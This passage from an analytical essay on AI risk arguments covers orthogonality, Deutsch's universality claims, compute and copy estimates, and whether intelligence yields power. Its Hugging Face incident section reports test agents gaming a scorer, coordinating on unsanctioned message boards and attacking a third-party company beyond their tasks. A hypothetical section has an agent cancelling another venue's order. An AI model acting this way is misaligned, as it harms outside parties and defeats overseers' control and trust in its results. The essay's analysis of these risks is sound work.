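The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a machine's goals without first deciding whether it is conscious. Predicting a chess computer's next move by calculating what every transistor will do is practically impossible, and working through its code is nearly as hard. Most opponents instead assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and he held that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably really does have beliefs and desires. Someone who agrees with Searle about what a desire is can reject that last claim and still use the stance, because people who face a dangerous system need to predict what it will do.

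The stance is not useful for every machine. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees predicts no more than a description of its switch does. With a chatbot the stance can mislead, because the same model may write as a pirate in one conversation and as a tax adviser in the next, and knowing what the pirate wants does little to help us predict the tax advice. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against reading human motives into machines, and borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines showed alien monsters carrying off women, which assumed that aliens would be attracted to the same things as the human artist. We have to watch how a system behaves to find out whether describing it as having a goal helps to predict what it does.

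Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently, does not depend on consciousness. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which would be as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing diseases. He allows for a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. He admits some exceptions to the thesis, since a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

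The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom points out that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. That would be a mistake, because developers do not pick goals at random. They train their systems to do what customers ask, and we cannot infer from the thesis how well that training works.

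### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a different fault in the case for AI risk. They reconstruct the case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They argue that to escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The second premise holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal without questioning the goal.

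Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. For the argument to work, the system must realise that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why its insight should stop there. Unless the system is only a Go program that can't look beyond the board, it should also be able to examine its own goal.

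Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go system could consider whether other things matter more than Go, but it needs a standard to compare goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. He uses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose sole aim is to make paperclips. If it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its current goal. An exception is blackmail. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip maker changed its goal, and promised a huge number of paperclips in return, the paperclip maker would agree because that would lead to more paperclips.

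Häggström admits his reply assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if three disputed claims about morality were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. Even then, people would be safe only if the moral truths favoured their survival. If the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, a machine acting on that truth might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

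Häggström has the stronger argument, because an agent can understand a moral reason without being motivated by it. A successful con artist, for example, understands trust very well but still abuses it. But Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, and people are the only general intelligences anyone has observed. Häggström attributes this flexibility to confusion about what we want. Today's AI systems might be similarly confused, since no programmer writes a final goal into a language model, and training could leave it with conflicting tendencies.

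The dispute matters less for Searle's argument than it may seem. Müller and Cannon themselves think highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They also quote a note in which Bostrom says that whether machines could have "true intentionality" is irrelevant to the concerns of his book.

### The same model with and without agency

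A system can be good at planning without being an agent. Suppose the manager of a conference centre needs 500 chairs by Friday. She describes the problem to a language model in a chat window, and it lists firms to try and drafts an email. She sends the email herself. If the first firm has no chairs, the model does nothing more until she asks again.

Now suppose that her IT department runs the same model, with the same stored numbers, in a loop. Tools let it search the web and send email, and a file of notes serves as its memory, so on Thursday it can use what it found out on Tuesday. It also has credentials, a payment card and the password to the company's ordering system, which make other people's systems accept its instructions as if they came from her. It writes to five firms, finds that four have no stock, bargains with the fifth and pays a deposit. The whole system now has agency, although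 the model is no more intelligent than before and nobody would say that access to a payment card had made it conscious.

The same change can turn bad advice into harm. The quickest way to get 500 chairs might be to cancel another venue's order and redirect the delivery. If the system suggested this in the chat window, the manager would turn it down. In the loop, the system could cancel the order itself, and the other venue may not find out until Friday. It could do this without malice if it had the means to act and its goal didn't rule out taking another venue's chairs.

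METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long various tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

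The time horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A set of tasks cannot accurately measure a system that can complete nearly all of them, so 12 hours is the latest useful figure.

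Success half the time is a modest standard, because a plan that required five such tasks in a row would work only about once in 32 attempts, although an agent that can check its work and try again would do better. These results are still hard to reconcile with Saba's fourth premise, because a system that could not tell whether it had completed a step would rarely finish work that takes a person several hours. But time horizons measure success at goals that researchers set, so they do not show what agents will do without being told to.

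### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on this question. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some impossible exercises.

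In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by METR, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents managed to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI later paused some of its training.

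The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false success, and the investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that some agents were looking for solutions to particular exercises, or for credentials and infrastructure that they could share. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others.

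The agents planned with a mix of true and false beliefs, which bears on Saba's claim that a planner has to know what is true. They found a shortcut to the flags within hours, and one agent checked the result against a real flag and reported that it matched. But they also believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had got by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' efforts to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack, were therefore based partly on a mistake. An agent has to be right often enough to make progress, but a false belief can lead it to go after targets it would otherwise have left alone.

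The attack was a means to an end, and no person had chosen it, much as no programmer chose the c-file for the rooks. If the agents were not conscious, then unconscious machinery decided to break into a company, at least in the sense in which a chess program decides on a move. If they were conscious, Searle's argument fails for a different reason, because a machine had the consciousness he said it lacked. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others, but whether it felt any excitement made no difference to Hugging Face. However, the agents were not trying to destroy anyone, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

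The 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. That is only partly reassuring, because many of the others may never have found the message board, and the vast majority of those active on it at the height of the attack took part. The investigators' numbers are more reliable than their conclusions about motives, which they inferred largely from the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. That reasoning may not reveal everything that caused an action. To examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

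It is also unclear how general the agents' goals were. A goal of passing the test would explain most of what they did, but so would a tendency to persist almost regardless of the consequences, which training might have strengthened. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The behaviour was therefore not new in July, though this does not prove that training had rewarded it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An agent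 whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to attack anyone when there is no test, but one that persists almost regardless of the consequences might do so during ordinary work.

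## Would an AI that works like a brain have only human powers?

A group of determined people could have done everything the agents did in their attack on Hugging Face. People who hold the human-parity version of the sceptical argument expect any AI that works like a brain to be limited to what people can do. They think it would be like one more person, and that no single person can bring down humanity. David Deutsch offers the best support for this view, though he defends only part of it. He argues that people and machines can understand the same things, but accepts that a thinking machine could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are".

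### Deutsch's argument

A machine is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can run any program that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their finite memory, and Deutsch thinks that brains are too. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, used this idea to answer people who worry that humans might one day be to AI systems as insects are to humans. He went through the steps more slowly with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview from 2022:

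1. The human brain is universal, so it can run any program, limited only by speed and memory.
2. No machine can do more than run any program, so the hardware of an AI can differ from a brain only in speed and memory.
3. People can extend their own thinking with whatever technology gives a machine more speed or memory.
4. Understanding comes from running the right kind of program, and people already have it.
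5. Therefore people can understand anything that an AI can.

The fourth premise is Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can find an explanation for anything that has one. They do it by guessing, criticising their guesses and guessing again. He thinks early humans already did this when they copied someone making a fire, because they had to work out the purpose of each action, such as cutting a groove in the wood and filling it with dry kindling. He thinks physicists came to understand quantum mechanics by the same process, and that there is no higher kind of thinking. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine that can think this way, and he would regard it as a person, with a person's rights.

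One objection is that some ideas may need special hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and others have suggested that a machine could never feel love because it lacks the necessary part of the brain. Deutsch replies that each part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that calculated the right signals and released the right chemicals could replace any missing part. Steven Byrnes made a similar claim about the brain as a whole.

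Brette would reject Deutsch's first premise, since he denies that anyone can load programs into a brain. Deutsch could reply with Turing's remark about a person with pencil and paper, but the man in Searle's Chinese room carries out a calculation without understanding it. Deutsch's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people are universal explainers.

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove this claim wrong. He defends it by arguing that anyone who says a problem is beyond human understanding has to explain why, since otherwise people could say the same about any problem. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, replied that nobody can check whether there are things humans cannot think of, because humans would be unable to think of them. The history of science gives Deutsch some support, since some people now understand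 quantum mechanics even though nothing in our ancestors' lives required it. That shows human understanding goes far beyond what evolution selected it for, but not that it has no limit.

### Patel's objections

Patel wrote in the summary of his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* that the theory "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". In the interview he mentioned a national survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy. He said these people could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. He argued that a problem affecting so many people cannot be faulty hardware, so it must lie in the ideas they have picked up and what they want to learn. He compared them with someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never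 want it enough to learn it.

The survey itself, which the US Department of Education published in 1993, fits Deutsch's answer better than Patel's description of it. Many of the adults at the lowest level could total an entry on a deposit slip, and a quarter of all adults at that level were immigrants who may have just started learning English.

Patel's evidence from twins is harder to explain away. He said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unknown trait that leads adults to treat them alike, perhaps without realising it. This is possible, but Patel pointed out that nobody has found such a trait. The psychologist Steven Pinker discussed the same evidence with Deutsch in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public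 Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Pinker takes the twin studies more seriously than Deutsch does, but he agreed that they do not show how genes produce their effects. For example, clever children may learn more because they spend more time in libraries.

Patel is probably right that people differ in how easily they learn, for reasons that are partly genetic. But Deutsch's conclusion is about what people could eventually understand, and slow learners might still come to understand as much as fast ones. Differences in productivity matter more for AI risk, and Deutsch accepts that these exist. In his essay *Creative Blocks*, quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be "thousands of times as productive" as most people, and could do enormous harm. If people who can all eventually understand the same things differ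 this much, an AI with the same range could also achieve far more than an ordinary person.

Patel also asked about a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do so. He thought the cat had made a guess and tested it, which would be a limited form of creativity. Deutsch thought the cat was running an inherited program that can deal with branches and undergrowth no cat has seen before, and that also happened to work on door handles. The disagreement matters because Deutsch's argument depends on creativity being all or nothing. If cats have a little and people have much more, a machine might have more still, and people might not be able to follow everything it thought.

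Finally, Patel asked whether a program trained on financial history could make its owner a trillion dollars. Deutsch replied that any profit would come from the owner's idea about how to search for trades, just as the money made from paperclips came from their inventor's idea. When Patel brought up AlphaZero, Deutsch said that a program could work out winning moves for itself in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas like the smartphone. He may be right about who deserves the credit, but the owner would have the trillion dollars either way, so a program that explains nothing could still give somebody a great deal of power.

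For the same reason, it is risky to use Deutsch's theory to dismiss present-day AI. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this by arguing that people create new explanations while language models only remix old material. That would put AI below people, not level with them as the human-parity version does. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch has accepted a test for general intelligence proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A future model would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it.

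### Speed and upgrades

Universality is about what a machine can compute eventually. When Deutsch told Pinker that an AGI could not exceed a universal Turing machine, Pinker answered that this was true in theory, with unlimited time and computing power, but that engineers have limited amounts of both. Deutsch agreed, and added that a universal machine also does not come with the knowledge of what program to run.

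Deutsch's example of a problem that takes too long is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a number of cities and back to the start. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. A person checking one route a second would need almost two billion years to try them all. A computer checking a billion routes a second would finish in about two years, and a better program would find the answer almost at once. The person and the computer can solve the same range of problems given enough time, but only the computer can solve this one fast enough to be useful to a delivery company.

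Deutsch answers that people can use the computer. He calls it a fallacy to think AGIs are uniquely dangerous because their hardware keeps improving, since the same technology will speed up human thought. He says people have been using technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. Technology does help people think, but a person using a fast machine still has to decide what to ask it, read the answer and decide what to do next.

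Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a job gets when only part of it is sped up. If a fraction p of the job is done s times as fast, the whole job is done 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose an analyst spends a fifth of her day reading and making decisions, and gives everything else to a machine that works 1,000 times as fast as she does. She will finish her work only about five times as fast as before. A machine that could do the whole job would finish it 1,000 times as fast, except where it had to wait for something in the outside world.

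To keep up, she would have to read and decide faster, which means changing her brain. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's memory and speed, and the available technology supports him. The implant that Neuralink put into its first patient in January 2024 had 1,024 electrodes, in a brain of about 86 billion neurons. It let the paralysed patient move a cursor by thinking, which helped him greatly but did not make him think faster. Deutsch's premise may come true one day. But engineers can put a new chip into a data centre as soon as it leaves the factory, while a new brain implant needs years of medical trials and then a separate operation for each person.

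A temporary lead can be enough to do great harm. In the early nineteenth century, the Ngāpuhi of northern New Zealand acquired muskets in large numbers before most other Māori tribes. They killed or enslaved thousands of people before their rivals, who were equally able to use muskets, caught up.

### Neurons and chips

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) was one of the first systematic accounts of what a mind might gain from running on a computer. Its list includes faster processing, more memory, easy copying and the mind's ability to change its own design. Bostrom made a similar list in *Superintelligence* (2014), with numbers that people still quote. The first two rows of the table below, and its figure for human working memory, are Bostrom's.

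| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | about 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Switching rate | about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Power | about 20 watts | 700 watts for one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip |
| Information in immediate use | four or five items | up to about a million short pieces of text, in some language models |
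| Exact copies | impossible at present | routine |

Signal speed limits how large a brain can be and still work as a unit. A signal travelling at 120 metres a second takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels about 375 kilometres in that time, so parts of a machine in different cities could in principle exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain do.

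The switching rates differ by a factor of ten million, but a computer's advantage in thinking speed, though large, can be far smaller than that. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, many of them active at once, whereas a chip has to fetch most of the numbers it works on from memory. If a language model's stored numbers take up 70 gigabytes, then in the simplest design the chip has to read all of them to produce each piece of text. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 48 pieces a second for one user, or about 36 words. That is about 14 times as fast as most people talk.

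The same chip can produce much more output in total if it works on several conversations at once, because it can read the stored numbers once and use them for every conversation. Each conversation goes no faster. This makes it cheaper to run many copies of a model than to make a single copy think very quickly.

Comparisons of brain and computer memory depend on what people count. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap phone. The estimate is based on how much people can learn and later recall. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stored even one bit, the brain would hold about 12.5 terabytes, or 100,000 times as much. Computers have a clearer advantage in exact recall, since they can store a library and retrieve any page without error.

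The brain has two advantages of its own. First, it needs much less experience to learn. Pinker told Deutsch that a child takes about three years to learn to speak, while GPT-4 would have needed the equivalent of 30,000 years of listening. He thinks children do this by working out what the people around them mean, and Deutsch agreed that they are forming explanations. Speed and copying reduce the machine's disadvantage. It can get through 30,000 years' worth of text in a few months, and its developers only have to train it once before they copy it.

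The brain's other advantage is that it uses very little energy, but the exact size of this advantage is unknown because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating it and got answers mostly between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, one chip could do the work of one brain, using 35 times as much power. At the top of his range, it would take 100 chips and 3,500 times as much power. At the bottom, one chip could do the work of 100 brains, using less power per brain than a real brain does.

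### Copying and shared learning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the brain uses little energy for the same reason that it cannot be copied. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he distinguished ordinary digital computation from what he called mortal computation. Digital chips use a lot of power to give exactly the same results as one another, so the stored numbers of a trained model work equally well on any of them. If one chip breaks, the numbers can be loaded onto another. A mortal computer would save energy by using cheap analogue parts, each slightly different, and learning to work with those differences. What it learned would be useless on any other hardware, and would be lost when its own hardware failed. Brains are like this, since no two people have the same neurons connected in the same way.

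Copying a digital model is quick. A file of 700 gigabytes, about the size of a large model, takes less than ten minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The copy has everything the original learned in training. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first has to wait for someone to go through years of medical school and practice, and she will have to learn for herself most of what her colleague knows.

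Deutsch does not think copying would give an AGI much of an advantage. He says a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy, which would make copying very costly. That would deter an AGI that had to pay for its own hardware. But most copies exist because a company expects customers to pay for them, and the company buys the hardware. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents just to run the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

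Copies can also pool what they learn. In training, developers usually split the text among many copies of a model. Each copy works out how its stored numbers should change to fit its own share of the text, the computers average these changes, and every copy then applies the average. So each copy also learns from the text the others have read. Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. People share knowledge mostly by talking, and he estimates a sentence conveys only about a hundred bits. Copies of a large model can exchange billions of numbers at each training step.

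However, this applies mainly to training. A released model's stored numbers normally stay fixed while it works, so a copy that learns something useful does not automatically pass it on to the others. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI had to write messages to each other, as people would. Developers can collect what the copies have written and train the next model on it, but that can take weeks or months.

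Having many copies is also less useful than having many different people, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent one per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would solve it would be more than 99.99 per cent, though somebody would still have to recognise the right answer. But if all the copies fail because their training left out the same piece of knowledge, adding more copies will not help. A fault that makes one copy behave badly will probably be present in all of them, whereas a company's 1,000 human employees rarely all become dishonest at the same time.

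Developers can edit a digital model as well as copy it. They can train it further, compare the new version with the old one, and restore the old one if they prefer it, which no teacher can do with a pupil. Such edits can make a system safer as well as more capable. But developers cannot directly delete a bad habit, because they do not know what most of the model's numbers do.

### Kelly's argument from cost

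In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a writer and co-founder of Wired, uses the differences between substrates to argue the opposite, that superhuman AI is a myth. He accepts that any universal computer can do what any other can, given unlimited time and memory. Because both are limited in practice, he thinks two very different kinds of hardware will never be equivalent. He concludes that very human-like thought would have to run on something very like human tissue, and that this would be so expensive that producing a human being, which takes nine months, would make more sense.

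Kelly is right that universality ignores time and cost, but he doesn't estimate the cost of running human-like thought on silicon. If an H100 costs $30,000 and lasts four years, and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the chip and its power come to about $8,100 a year, before the building, cooling and staff. If one chip could do the work of a brain, a machine worker would be far cheaper than most human ones. If it took 100 chips, as at the top of Carlsmith's range, the cost would be about $810,000 a year, and Kelly would be right about nearly every job, at least until chips became cheaper. If the program had to simulate the chemistry of every neuron in detail, it could cost vastly more.

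Kelly's argument also applies only to thought that closely resembles human thought. He expects machines to think in ways that do not exist in nature and to solve problems that people cannot solve alone, and he considers this difference the chief benefit of AI. But thinking unlike a person would not make an AI safer if it found an unfamiliar way to design a weapon. So even if Kelly is right about the cost of imitating people, he has not shown that there is a limit on what AI can do.

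Kelly also argues that because engineers always face trade-offs, a general-purpose mind cannot beat specialists at everything, just as no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial minds in the same way. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a person can get from food, so more of one ability may well mean less of another. A data centre can run a program for chemistry next to a program for persuasion, and its owner can add chips when both need more computing power. Kelly may still be right that no single program will be best at everything, but a group of programs that work together would not need one that is.

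Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum possible intelligence, since nothing else in physics is infinite. There may well be a maximum, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached it with neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, in a skull that holds about one and a half litres.

### How many copies?

If each copy of an AI could do only what a person can do, the number of copies would still matter. Holden Karnofsky estimated this number in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He started from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Once a developer has finished training, it still has the computers, and it can use them to run copies. A copy-year is one copy running for one year:

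copy-years = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations, and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computation used for training could run 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7), or roughly 300 million, copies for a year. Karnofsky pointed out that this is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between five and ten per cent of the world's working-age population.

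He took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computation a powerful AI might need. His figure for running a copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. With her central estimate and the same amount of training, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. But he also chose a low figure for training, because he wanted to describe a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He notes that her central estimates would give more copies, though later.

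The numbers are much smaller for today's models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its DeepSeek-V3 model uses 37 billion of its stored numbers to process each piece of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per stored number used for each piece of text, and running the model takes two. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A copy that writes 50 pieces of text a second needs about 3.7 × 10^12 operations a second, so the compute used for training could run about 28,000 copies for a year.

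Training on a piece of text takes three times as much compute as writing one, whatever the model's size, so the developer can use its training compute to write three times as much text as the model trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion pieces. One copy running nonstop writes about 1.6 billion a year.

Leading American companies no longer publish such figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If a copy of a model like that needs 10^13 operations a second, the computation used to train it would run it for about 1.6 million copy-years. With Karnofsky's 10^14, it would be about 160,000. The largest models of 2026 have probably taken more computation to train. Karnofsky's answer is much higher than these mainly because his training figure is 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

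These are upper estimates, because chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them, and models need extra computation to read long documents. They also count years of output without adjusting for its quality. Grok 4 could not do everything a person can do at a computer, so 1.6 million copies were not equivalent to 1.6 million employees.

In another respect, the calculation understates the number of copies. If training took three months, the developer's computers could get through all those copy-years in three months by running more than six million copies of the Grok-sized model at once. The developer could also run fewer copies faster, as far as the hardware allows. In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies would then earn money to rent more computers, though whether they could turn their numbers into power is a separate question.

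The human-parity version of the argument is wrong to compare one AI with one person. The substrate a mind runs on greatly affects how fast it works, how many copies of it there are and what each copy costs. That matters even though the argument's defenders may be right that an AI that worked like a brain would understand nothing people cannot, and the substrate may make no difference to what a mind can eventually compute. To rescue the argument, they would have to show that human-level AI will remain too expensive to run in large numbers. With today's chips, that could be true only near the top of Carlsmith's range.

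## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Running many fast copies of an AI would produce a great deal of capability, but Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who writes the site Idle Words, doubts that it would produce much power. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk named after Bostrom's book, he grants that the brain is an ordinary, though extraordinarily complicated, configuration of matter and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He says evolution had no direct route from the cheetah to the motorcycle, but it made people, who built motorcycles, and engineers might likewise build minds that evolution could not produce directly. He therefore accepts most of the argument from the brain, but he still finds the case for a dangerous superintelligence "somewhat silly", partly because he doesn't believe that the cleverer creature always gets its way.

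### Cats and emus

Cegłowski's first example is the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could know a great deal about how cats behave, but he could not talk an unwilling cat into going in. Cegłowski expects the objection that Hawking was disabled, and replies that a new AI would be in the same position, sitting on a server and able only to talk. He then considers Einstein, who could grab the cat. But Cegłowski argues that this would be brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and that the cat might be able to fight him off.

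Cegłowski's example of Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier tells us little about what intelligent creatures can do with their usual tools and helpers, because a person alone with a cat lacks most of what normally makes people powerful. Hawking would have asked somebody else to do it, and that person could have used a towel, a tin of tuna or, at worst, a sedative from the vet. The cat also understands hardly any language, while an AI would be talking to people, who follow written instructions from strangers every day. And even if the cat stays out of the carrier, people still control most of its life, including where it lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. Cegłowski is right, though, that predicting what a creature will do is different from controlling it.

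His third example does include tools and helpers. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging crops, and the emus scattered and mostly survived. Cegłowski tells the story as a joke, and the details make it a weaker example than it sounds. The force sent to Western Australia in 1932 was a major and two soldiers, with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds, against some 20,000 birds. By the major's count, they killed 986. The authorities then relied on bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, settlers and seal hunters had wiped out the local emus about a century earlier without an army. People did have overwhelming power over emus, but it came mostly from large numbers of hunters with a reason to hunt, not from outwitting the birds in battle.

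### Elephants, mice and apes

Bostrom argues that a fairly small improvement over other animals' brains gave humans control of the planet, so a further improvement might give a machine control over humans. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that brains had grown by much more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, but Davis asked, "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, yet elephants do not rule mice. The researcher Katja Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could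 think it overwhelmingly likely.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). It argued that we can learn little about machines from the differences between mammals' brains, because the advantages expected of machines, such as speed and easy copying, would have been hard for evolution to produce. It also argued that a machine could dominate people without being omnipotent, just as people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being able to do everything.

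Part of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means. MIRI uses the word for the abilities that help an agent solve practical problems and shape the future, apart from its physical strength and surroundings. In that sense, intelligence brings power almost by definition. Davis means things like brain size and processing speed, and he is right that more of those doesn't necessarily bring more power.

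The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one species can have a decisive advantage over a close relative. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's. There are a few hundred thousand chimpanzees in the wild and eight billion people, and what happens to the chimpanzees depends largely on what people do with the forests where they live. But the comparison does not show which difference between the two species produced the advantage.

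The timing suggests that individual intelligence alone did not give humans their power. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time there were at most a few million people, living by hunting and gathering. Farming, cities, engines and computers all arrived in roughly the last 12,000 years, far too quickly for a change in the brain to explain them. In *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 online discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book, one commenter argued that the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age people had spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees had not. They could live in cold places because they had fire and sewn clothing, which each generation learned about from the one before.

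Chimpanzees learn from each other too, but they add little to what they learn. The brain must have mattered, since a chimpanzee raised with access to human knowledge would not master it. Plausibly, some change in our ancestors' brains let them learn from each other so well that knowledge began to accumulate, and that knowledge then gave humans most of their power. Researchers disagree about what the change was. Another commenter in the discussion listed three candidates: the use of symbols, the ability to nest one idea inside another, and the ability to share goals.

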